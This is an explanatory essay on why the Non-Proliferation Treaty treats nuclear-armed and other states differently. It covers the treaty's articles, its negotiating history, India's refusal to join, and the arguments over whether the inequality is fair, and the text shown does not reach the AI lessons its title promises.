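# Why nuclear rules are contested: the divide between nuclear-armed and other states, and its lessons for AI agreements

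## What do nuclear rules require, and of which states?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may possess nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now includes almost every state. Five members, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, count as nuclear-weapon states and keep their arsenals. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

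France and Brazil show how the treaty's rules differ between states. Both abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activity, and both joined later. As a member, France may hold nuclear weapons, design new ones and add to its stock. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the French inventory at about 370 warheads in January 2026, some 80 of them retired and awaiting dismantlement. Two months later President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered more, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Brazil may not build or accept any nuclear weapons. It may run reactors and enrich uranium to fuel them, but it must open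 all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors. They visit French civilian plants only because the French government has volunteered those plants for inspection.

### Safety, security and safeguards

People may use "nuclear safety guidelines" to mean any of three bodies of rules, only one of which treats nuclear-armed states, such as France, differently from other states, such as Brazil.

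Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and harmful releases of radiation. The IAEA's Statute authorises the agency to set safety standards, which cover nuclear, radiation, transport and waste safety according to IAEA (2018), a safety glossary that the agency has since replaced. Nuclear security means protecting material and facilities against theft and sabotage. The agency issues "standards" for safety but "guidance" for security, and its current glossary, IAEA (2022), keeps this distinction. An IAEA factsheet describes security as inseparable from national security concerns, which probably helps explain the softer word. The agency's secretariat sends each draft of the security guidance to all member states for 120 days of formal review.

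Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The term can confuse American readers because US regulators also use it for domestic measures that include guards and physical protection, roughly what the IAEA calls security (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, glossary entry *Safeguards*).

Safety standards and security guidance apply to armed and unarmed states on the same terms, and governments that object to them do so for reasons other than unequal treatment. Safeguards depend on a state's status under the NPT. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists the type of agreement for each class of state. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty sign comprehensive agreements, which cover all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon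 states have "voluntary offer" agreements. States outside the treaty may accept "item-specific" agreements, which cover only particular facilities or materials. The IAEA applied these in India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024.

By the IAEA's count, three non-nuclear members of the treaty had still not brought the compulsory comprehensive safeguards agreement into force at 30 June 2025. Another 138 states had gone beyond the treaty's requirements by adding an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

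### What each article demands, and of whom

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has only eleven articles, and a few of them cause most of the argument.

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. It does not bar the five from helping each other make weapons. Britain can therefore develop its next warhead in parallel with an American one, as Kristensen and Korda describe, without either government breaching the article.

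Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help in making them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government cannot avoid it by saying that a device is meant for a peaceful use such as digging canals.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges non-nuclear-weapon states, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. It also bars all members, including those five, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material involved.

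Article IV protects all members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided the activity conforms with Articles I and II. Under the article, members with the technology should also help those without it, especially developing countries. The text does not prohibit any civilian technology. This makes enrichment a difficult case, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators enrich the uranium further.

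Article VI is a single sentence and also binds all members, although only the nuclear-armed ones have nuclear arsenals to give up. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article doesn't specify a number of warheads, a deadline for disarmament or an inspector. Article III, by contrast, gave the original non-nuclear members 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements, and required those agreements to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks.

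Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The departing state must decide for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must state what those events are. The article also required a conference after twenty-five years to choose between extending the treaty for fixed periods and extending it indefinitely. On 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Non-nuclear states gave up the chance of a later renewal vote, at which they could have asked what the five nuclear-weapon states had done in the meantime.

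Iran is currently testing how well the exit clause works as a threat. It ratified the treaty in 1970 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In late October 2026, UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, relaying Al Jazeera, reported that the Iranian parliament had ten proposals to withdraw. On 1 November the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated that Iran remained a member and upheld its commitments, according to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). Three weeks later Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said that members would pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided on it, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

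### The 1967 cut-off

Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The rest of the treaty depends on this definition. The dates and totals below come from Kristensen and Korda, who stress that all the warhead figures are estimates.

| State | First test | Warheads, January 2026 | Nuclear-weapon state under the NPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
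| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Yes |
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | 5,420 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Yes |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Yes |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Yes |
| India | 1974 | 190 | No |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | No |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | No |
| Israel | No confirmed test | 90 | No |

The world has 12,187 nuclear warheads, and the five hold 11,677 of them, about 96 per cent. About 9,745 warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than SIPRI's estimate a year earlier. The world total still fell because Russia and the United States kept dismantling retired weapons.

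The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon by the end of 1966, so no other state can enter the category. India has had nuclear weapons for decades, but the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it could join only by giving them up. The cutoff has a sound purpose. If the definition covered any state that had tested a weapon, a government could gain privileged status by testing one, and the treaty would reward the spread of weapons it exists to prevent. The drawback is that a cutoff based on test dates does not justify trusting those states in particular with the bomb, which mattered a good deal to India when it refused to sign.

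Changing the definition would be close to impossible. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Each of the five can therefore veto any change to its own status.

### The treaty as an exchange

Diplomats usually describe the NPT as a bargain. The non-nuclear members renounce the bomb and accept inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the armed members to disarm. The UN calls non-proliferation, peaceful uses and disarmament the treaty's three "pillars". In SIPRI's release, its director, Karim Haggag, describes a "grand bargain" in which other states will not build nuclear forces if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament.

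Members argue over all three pillars at the Review Conference, the meeting normally held every five years to assess the treaty. The latest closed on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes continuing divisions over each pillar. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation obligations if they neglected their own under Article VI (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

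The treaty's text only partly supports reading it as a bargain. Article IV makes peaceful use conditional on non-proliferation, but no clause similarly makes the non-nuclear members' promise in Article II depend on the disarmament obligation in Article VI. A non-nuclear member that thinks disarmament has stalled can leave the treaty, but it cannot suspend part of its promise while it remains a member.

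The preamble also gives a motive that has little to do with a trade between armed and unarmed states. The parties declare their belief that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". On this view, Brazil benefits directly when Argentina stays unarmed, whatever France does, and Brazil makes its own promise in return for Argentina's. If the treaty is mainly a trade between armed and unarmed states, slow disarmament gives the unarmed states a reason to withhold cooperation, but if it is mainly a pact of restraint among neighbours, withholding cooperation hurts those neighbours first.

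### Four groups of states

The NPT has two classes of member. In practice, states fall into four groups, because some non-nuclear members have an ally's promise of nuclear protection, and some nuclear-armed states never joined the treaty or say they have left.

| Group | Weapons | IAEA inspection | Disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nuclear-weapon states | May keep them; may not transfer them or help non-nuclear states to get them | Voluntary, at civilian sites they offer | Must negotiate in good faith |
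| Non-nuclear members under an ally's nuclear protection (33) | May not make, acquire or control them | Compulsory, on all peaceful nuclear material | Must negotiate in good faith |
| Other non-nuclear members (about 150) | May not make, acquire or control them | Compulsory, on all peaceful nuclear material | Must negotiate in good faith |
| Armed states outside the treaty (India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea) | No NPT duty | Chosen items only in India, Israel and Pakistan; no inspectors in North Korea | No NPT duty |

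The United Nations lists 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts five non-members among the 197 states that could belong, which would leave 192. North Korea complicates any count because it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and members have never agreed on whether it validly left.

Germany and Brazil have the same duties under the treaty, but Germany is also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Norwegian People's Aid counts 33 such "umbrella" states, 32 of them aligned with the United States and one, Belarus, with Russia. This protection has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or began weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, and *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*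 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes American protection as partly a means of preventing such programmes.

Nuclear sharing blurs the line between having the bomb and not having it. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in five or six European NATO countries, including Germany. In a war, some of the hosts would deliver the bombs with their own aircraft. The argument that this complies with Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on the weapons staying in American custody. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) notes growing criticism of the allies' reliance on nuclear deterrence from other non-nuclear members of the treaty.

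### Three different complaints

Critics who call the nuclear order unfair may be objecting to unequal rights, unkept promises or uneven enforcement. People often conflate these objections, although each has different evidence and a different remedy.

The objection to unequal rights is to the treaty's text, so it would remain even if every state complied fully, as long as France had weapons that Brazil may not have. Khatiri, writing for the Middle East Forum, a US think tank hostile to Iran's government, reports that on 24 October 2026 the Paydari Front, a hardline Iranian party, objected to a two-tier system of haves and have-nots and called for withdrawal from the treaty. By his account, the party concluded that Iran needs its own nuclear weapons. Other governments draw the opposite conclusion and want to ban nuclear weapons for everyone. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons,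 adopted in 2017, bans them for its parties.

Whether the inequality is permanent matters a great deal here. An early draft at the 2026 Review Conference included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely. The United Nations lists this principle among the passages that negotiators removed or weakened before the final version.

The complaint about unkept promises is that the five nuclear-weapon states have not done what Article VI requires. Someone who makes it can accept the two classes of states as a temporary arrangement. Hans Kristensen says in SIPRI's release that the nuclear-weapon states are sidelining their disarmament commitments and even walking away from them. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, quoted by Geo News (2026), blamed a handful of armed states and certain allies for frustrating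 disarmament. Warhead numbers are relevant to this complaint but cannot settle it alone, because Article VI requires negotiation in good faith and sets no totals. Deep cuts, or serious talks about them, would answer the complaint without changing the treaty.

Enforcement is uneven when powerful governments punish one state for conduct they overlook in another. A critic may object to this even while thinking the rules fair and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states sincere. At the 2026 conference, the American representative called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" and said it had refused inspectors access and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's representative replied that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons.

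Israel has about 90 nuclear warheads but has never joined the NPT, so it has not violated the treaty. Iran did join and is accused of violating it. A lawyer can therefore argue that treating the two states differently is consistent. Iran's government can reply that a state should not benefit from having refused the rules, but this is an objection to how the treaty assigns rights and duties, which more even-handed inspections would not resolve.

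## Why did most states accept an unequal treaty, and why did India refuse?

Ireland was the first country to raise the spread of nuclear weapons as a separate question at the United Nations. According to the UN's legal history of the treaty, *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), Ireland presented a draft resolution on 17 October 1958 to the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. The draft proposed a study of the dangers. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a stronger Irish text calling for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or share the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire any. Ireland did not ask the armed states to give up anything they already had, so the division between armed and other states that later caused so much resentment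 was there from the start.

Many governments thought they had little time to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to build the bomb had so far done so. In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of these were rich industrial countries that never built one. Carl Robichaud recounts both statements in the magazine *Asterisk*.

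Disagreement over West Germany held up the talks. The United States was considering a NATO nuclear force that several allies would own and crew together, and the Soviet government refused any treaty that would let West Germany share in such a force. As late as 1966, according to the United Nations record, a delegate told the First Committee that an irreparable step by West Germany was "a real possibility".

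The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, used the delay to set conditions. On 19 November 1965 the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, the United Nations' *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), which set out principles for the treaty. The treaty was to have no loopholes, lead towards disarmament, contain workable provisions and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons from their territory. It was also to embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, a phrase governments have quoted against the nuclear-weapon states ever since.

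Two weeks before the vote, a delegate said that any treaty would have to rest from the outset on agreement between the nuclear powers, with due consideration for the views of everyone else (United Nations, *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965)). The negotiation then largely went that way.

### What the unarmed states asked for

Most of the treaty's drafting took place in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. Its eight non-aligned members were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). In 1965 they said that a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons should come with, or lead to, tangible steps to halt the arms race and reduce stocks. In August 1966 they submitted two joint memoranda, one on non-proliferation and one on a comprehensive test ban, which would have restricted the armed states as well as the unarmed ones. Both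 memoranda appear in the United Nations report of the committee's work that year.

By the following summer the United States had dropped the plan for a shared NATO force. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of the UN yearbook for 1967, describes the separate but identical drafts that the two superpowers submitted on 24 August 1967. Article III, on inspection, was blank because the two governments had not agreed on a formula. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as an intention. Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, all allied with one of the superpowers, supported the text without reservations. Other members of the committee asked for changes.

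| Request in 1967 | Who made it | Result in the 1968 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Move the promises on disarmament and peaceful uses from the preamble into binding articles | Mexico | Articles IV, V and VI |
| Specific measures to stop making weapons and destroy stocks | Romania; India also wanted production to stop | A duty to negotiate, with no measures listed |
| A right to build nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes | Brazil, India | No such right; Article V offers a share in the benefits of other states' peaceful explosions |
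| Security guarantees for states that give up the bomb | United Arab Republic, Romania, Nigeria, India | Nothing in the treaty |
| Inspection of the armed states' civilian plants, phased in gradually | Sweden | No such duty |
| A fixed term that members could renew or leave | Italy | Twenty-five years, then a conference on extension |

Mexico got more than India because it asked for something the superpowers could concede without giving up much. They would accept a duty to negotiate about disarmament, which became Article VI, but not a duty to stop producing warheads by a certain date. In early 1968 Sweden secured a few extra words, including the commitment to end the arms race "at an early date". Article VI gave the non-aligned states a legal but vague basis for complaint.

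Article IV was a more solid gain because it turned a general statement about access into a right. The idea of trading technology for restraint was older than the treaty. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had managed non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, said that under the "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s the United States exported peaceful technology in the hope that recipients would use it only peacefully. He said it also expected the exports to give it some leverage over them. Article IV gave recipients a claim to the technology that did not depend wholly on American goodwill.

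Brazil and India failed to win the right to conduct their own peaceful nuclear explosions, because a device that can dig a canal is physically a bomb. Article V therefore left the devices with the nuclear-weapon states, which were to provide explosions as a service, charging as little as possible and nothing for research and development. They have never provided a significant service of this kind, so the concession was worth very little.

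The request for protection mattered most to countries with a hostile nuclear neighbour and no ally, and India was the clearest example. The superpowers responded outside the treaty, through Security Council resolution 255 of 19 June 1968, in which the council welcomed the intention of some members to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty that came under nuclear attack or threat. Any permanent member can veto the council's decisions, so a victim could not count on the council to act. Romania had wanted nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none. All five gave harmonised statements of that sort only in April 1995, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

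### The vote of June 1968

The final bargaining took place in New York in spring 1968. A French diplomatic report in the Wilson Center's digital archive credits Italy and Mexico with forcing the superpowers to make changes on behalf of states without nuclear weapons. It calls these concessions "more apparent than real" and says they gave several delegations a pretext to accept the text "under intense Soviet and American pressure". France opposed the treaty at the time, so its diplomats may have been quick to see coercion. But they were writing for their own ministry, so the remark carries more weight than a public speech would.

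Some of the late changes support the French reading. According to the United Nations record of the First Committee, the sponsors added language to the Assembly's resolution, not the treaty, affirming that members would be able to acquire nuclear materials and processing equipment for peaceful purposes. The same resolution said that effective disarmament measures must follow "as soon as possible" and affirmed the sovereign equality of all states, as the United Nations committee report shows. The unarmed states' strongest statement on the timing of disarmament was therefore in a nonbinding resolution rather than in the treaty.

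The General Assembly voted on the treaty on 12 June. The official voting record, the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), lists 95 states in favour, 4 against (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstaining. Of the eight non-aligned countries from the Geneva committee, Brazil, Burma and India abstained and the other five voted yes, although none had got the balance it asked for.

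France abstained too. Its embassy in Washington complained in a letter, quoted in Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear nations. But its UN delegate promised that France would behave exactly as the signatories did. President de Gaulle's government could object on principle because France would keep its weapons whether or not it signed.

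### Two explanations of why states joined

The usual explanation is that the treaty was a bargain that benefited both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues that nobody could force the armed states to disarm or the others to give up the right to build weapons, so the rules had to serve the core interests of the unarmed states while tolerating existing arsenals, at least temporarily. On this account, the unarmed states accepted inequality because the likely alternative was a world with twenty or more nuclear powers, some of them their neighbors.

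Sweden is the best example. It had a nuclear weapons programme and the industry to complete it. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the American government that Sweden could make nuclear weapons fairly quickly but had no desire to, and that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Verdier (2008) quotes the exchange in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. Sweden would have welcomed a promise of disarmament, but a treaty that reliably kept West Germany without nuclear weapons was valuable to it even if the Soviet Union never scrapped a warhead.

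Other countries gave up very little. Verdier, a political scientist, lists Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the states that were at peace with their neighbours and had no large nuclear ambitions. These states ratified quickly and gained access to American fuel for research reactors. Their membership shows that the terms were acceptable to countries with no use for a bomb, but not that a state with a serious reason to want one would have accepted them.

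The rival explanation is that the superpowers acted as a cartel, writing rules to keep the weapons to themselves and making their allies and clients sign. Several facts fit this explanation. The two governments wrote the main drafts between them, left out the article on which they disagreed, and rejected nearly every request to limit their own forces. In *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an article from the Reagan years, Nye calls non-proliferation the oldest area of Soviet-American cooperation in arms control.

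They could make their allies comply because those allies depended on them for protection. When South Korea later tried to buy a French plutonium-separation plant, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase. Verdier describes a similar episode in Taiwan in 1975–76. Robichaud also cites research by the historian Jonathan Hunt suggesting that bargains within alliances, along with the treaty's "grand bargain", restrained regional powers.

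Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two explanations. They argue that widespread restraint requires the superpowers to coerce some states, as in a cartel, but that they can manage this only if most states comply willingly, as in a bargain. The superpowers also had to act together, because if only the United States had punished its allies for seeking the bomb, the Soviet Union could have exploited the resulting quarrels. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and report that the results support it.

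Verdier reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model of two regional rivals. Let *z* be the intensity of their rivalry and *c* the cost of building nuclear weapons, with *z* greater than *c*. The payoffs are:

- If neither state arms, each gets 0.
- If both arm, each gets −*c*, since they have paid for weapons and gained no advantage.
- If only one arms, it gets *z* − *c* and its unarmed rival gets −*z*.

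This is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer that neither armed. Now suppose the superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and complying, and impose a penalty *d* for staying out. If the rival is unarmed, a state that joins gets *a*, and a state that refuses and arms gets *z* − *c* − *d*. It will therefore join if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

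The condition comes out the same if the rival has armed. In words, the reward and penalty together must be worth at least as much as the advantage of being the only one with the bomb. If the rivalry is worth 5 and a weapons programme costs 2, the superpowers must find incentives worth 3. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

A single treaty offers every member the same *a*. To win over the state with the fiercest rivalry, the superpowers would have to offer all the others more than they need to join. The superpowers do better to write modest terms for everyone, add private deals for states that need more, and leave out those that would require too much. Verdier sorts the actual cases this way. Mexico joined on the treaty's terms, South Korea needed an American guarantee and American threats, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out.

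Verdier's model leaves out the promise to disarm, which he notes the superpowers never kept. He also says that his article does not try to cover all the politics of the treaty. He nevertheless finds a statistical relation between a state's costs, the incentives it received and its decision to join. If the model does explain who joined, then the promise to disarm was probably not the deciding reason for many governments.

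The prisoner's dilemma fits Sweden less well. In that model, a rival's restraint is never enough by itself, because each state's best outcome is to be the only one armed. But Erlander said that Sweden did not want the bomb unless Germany got it. A government with those preferences needs assurance about its neighbour more than a bribe. Many of the countries that joined without much pressure may have been in Sweden's position, which would help explain why the superpowers had so few states left to coerce.

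Historians have also questioned Coe and Vaynman's account of the superpowers' motives. Coe and Vaynman argue that trouble with newly armed allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union, persuaded both governments to cooperate. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews by several scholars, the historian Leopoldo Nuti replies that the Soviet government's main worry was always Germany. He puts more weight on the growth of Soviet forces, arguing that once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, sharing nuclear weapons with allies became too dangerous for Washington. He does not dispute that the superpowers colluded.

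The pressure also had limits. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the Cold War division gave states outside the treaty chances to evade the superpowers, and that American non-proliferation policy grew stronger when the division ended. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out in the early years, which is consistent with that argument, and several of them had active weapons programmes.

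On balance, the combined explanation fits the evidence best. A pure cartel would have had no need to negotiate over Articles IV and VI, and threats against South Korea would have been unnecessary if the treaty were purely a bargain. The combined explanation implies that the arrangement depends on continued superpower cooperation. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding it.

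### India's case for refusing

India had been a leading advocate of disarmament. In 1954 its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear testing, and in 1965 India proposed a non-discriminatory treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its main demand in Geneva in 1967 was therefore that the treaty stop the nuclear powers from making weapons as well as stop other states from acquiring them. Indian diplomats called the growth of existing arsenals "vertical" proliferation and the arming of new states "horizontal" proliferation, and objected that the draft dealt only with horizontal proliferation.

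India's security had also got worse. China attacked across the Himalayan border in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. A war with Pakistan followed in 1965. Indian governments sought a guarantee against nuclear attack but found none they trusted. India was non-aligned, so it had no superpower protector. The treaty's cut-off date recognised India's main rival, China, as a nuclear-weapon state and barred India from that status. In Verdier's terms, India had an intense rivalry and the treaty offered it a small reward. The treaty could not reassure India about China as it had reassured Sweden about Germany, because it could not disarm China.

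The comparison with apartheid goes back to this period. In May 1967, V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, told the disarmament committee that states without nuclear weapons could tolerate an apartheid in weapons but not in peaceful nuclear development. India was then defending, among other things, its freedom to build nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert and described it as peaceful. India had not signed the treaty, so the test did not break it. But the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the Canadian government regarded the explosion as a breach of that understanding. The test also strengthened the case for the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives that India had opposed, because nobody could show how the device differed from a bomb.

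India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, this time openly for weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the decision in the American journal Foreign Affairs. His article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), is the best-known statement of the Indian case. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* had already applied the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to American sanctions on Pakistan that February.

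Singh argues partly from consistency. He asks why nuclear weapons should make the five recognised powers safer but India dangerous, and why deterrence should work in the West but fail in South Asia. He points out that nuclear weapons protect many states that don't own them. Japan, South Korea, Australia and members of NATO rely on another state's arsenal, and Russia has its own. He writes that only Africa and southern Asia remain outside this protection. He uses "nuclear apartheid" to mean these different standards of national security, more than the fact that five states have the bomb.

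Singh also argues from India's circumstances. By his account, China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme, and the United States had been unable or unwilling to stop it. He says the indefinite extension of the treaty in 1995 made the five arsenals legitimate for ever. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 then could not enter into force without India and 43 other named states, although India had said it would not join. Singh says that India could have kept an undeclared capability in a world that had not formally legitimised nuclear weapons, but that after 1995 it had to test. As a remedy, he proposes either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

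The tests complicate this case. Singh writes that India had to "update and validate" the capability it had demonstrated in 1974, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the 1974 device was for peaceful use. He also treats the spread of nuclear technology to Pakistan and the Gulf as a threat. If deterrence makes India's weapons harmless, it is unclear why it would not also make Pakistan's harmless. Nor does he say how far the right to equal security extends.

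The 1998 tests also changed what India was asking for. In 1967 it had wanted the armed states to accept limits. Three decades later it declared itself a nuclear-weapon state and said this was a fact that needed no one's permission. Singh offered restraint, including a moratorium on further tests and agreements not to use nuclear weapons first. But India's arming did not help the non-aligned countries that had kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, a promise India had refused to make, and it left Pakistan's neighbours with a second nuclear power to worry about.

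Indian and other South Asian critics made much the same point at the time. An essay in Himal, a South Asian magazine, mocked the idea of fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. It argued that India was more secure than it had been ten years earlier because relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and that the tests betrayed India's doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus that nuclear weapons were essential to security and to a public desire for international recognition. It suggests that another government might well have tested sooner or later.

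Singh denied that domestic politics had played a part in the tests, reasoning that a single small explosion would have been enough to please voters. That is a reasonable point about the number and variety of tests, but it does not rule out a search for status. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, took the argument about the rules seriously. In his account, published by Brookings (2016), the tests reflected long-standing differences over those rules.

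None of this refutes the charge that the treaty is unequal, because a government with mixed motives can still be right that a rule is unfair. But the tests do undermine India's claim to speak for the unarmed states, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened that claim further in 2008 when it exempted India from a central condition of nuclear trade.

### Can the inequality be justified?

Joseph Nye gave the classic defence of the treaty in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (Foreign Policy, 1985). He argued from consequences and did not claim that the nuclear powers deserve their weapons. Each additional nuclear state adds to the risk of accident, theft or war, especially while its forces are new and vulnerable, and a nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it. All states, including unarmed ones, may therefore be better off under an unequal distribution that keeps the risk low than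 if every state had the bomb.

Nye defends the inequality on the condition, broadly, that the armed states keep nuclear weapons only for defence, take special care to reduce the risk of use, do not exploit their advantage over others, and work to reduce their reliance on the weapons over time. A state that accepts this reasoning can tolerate the inequality without regarding it as permanent or as a mark of superior status. The reasoning resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit those who have least, though here the benefit is safety.

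The political scientist Kenneth Waltz disputed the premise that the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world more dangerous. He thought that "more may be better", because nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. If he was right, the inequality protects nobody and Singh's questions have no good answer. But Waltz's argument depends on every new nuclear state controlling its weapons well and every leader being deterred. Uncertainty about whether these conditions would hold favours Nye's position, because one failure could outweigh decades of caution.

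The more damaging objection to Nye's (2022) argument accepts his premises and applies his conditions. Russia has invaded Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders. Nye agrees that Russia brazenly broke its promise, but maintains that all countries would gain more in the long term from a strong non-proliferation regime than from their own arsenals. Even if that is true of countries in general, it may be false for one whose nuclear-armed neighbour wants its land. Nye's argument also leaves the armed states to judge their own conduct, since the treaty has no penalty for failing his conditions.

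In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald focuses less on total risk than on what nuclear-armed and unarmed states owe each other. The unarmed states accepted heavier restrictions on the understanding that the armed states would move towards disarmament in return. If the armed states do not, the treaty can make the world safer and still be unfair to the states that kept their side of the bargain. She also sees a practical value in fairness, because governments that feel cheated have less reason to support stricter rules.

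Most unarmed states may have joined the treaty chiefly to restrain their neighbours. Verdier's results point that way, since he can account for membership without the promise to disarm. A defender of the treaty can therefore reply that these states got what they chiefly wanted, but they still have a claim under Article VI, just as a worker who takes a job mainly for the salary is still owed the pension in the contract. The strength of that claim depends on what the article requires, which its drafters left vague.

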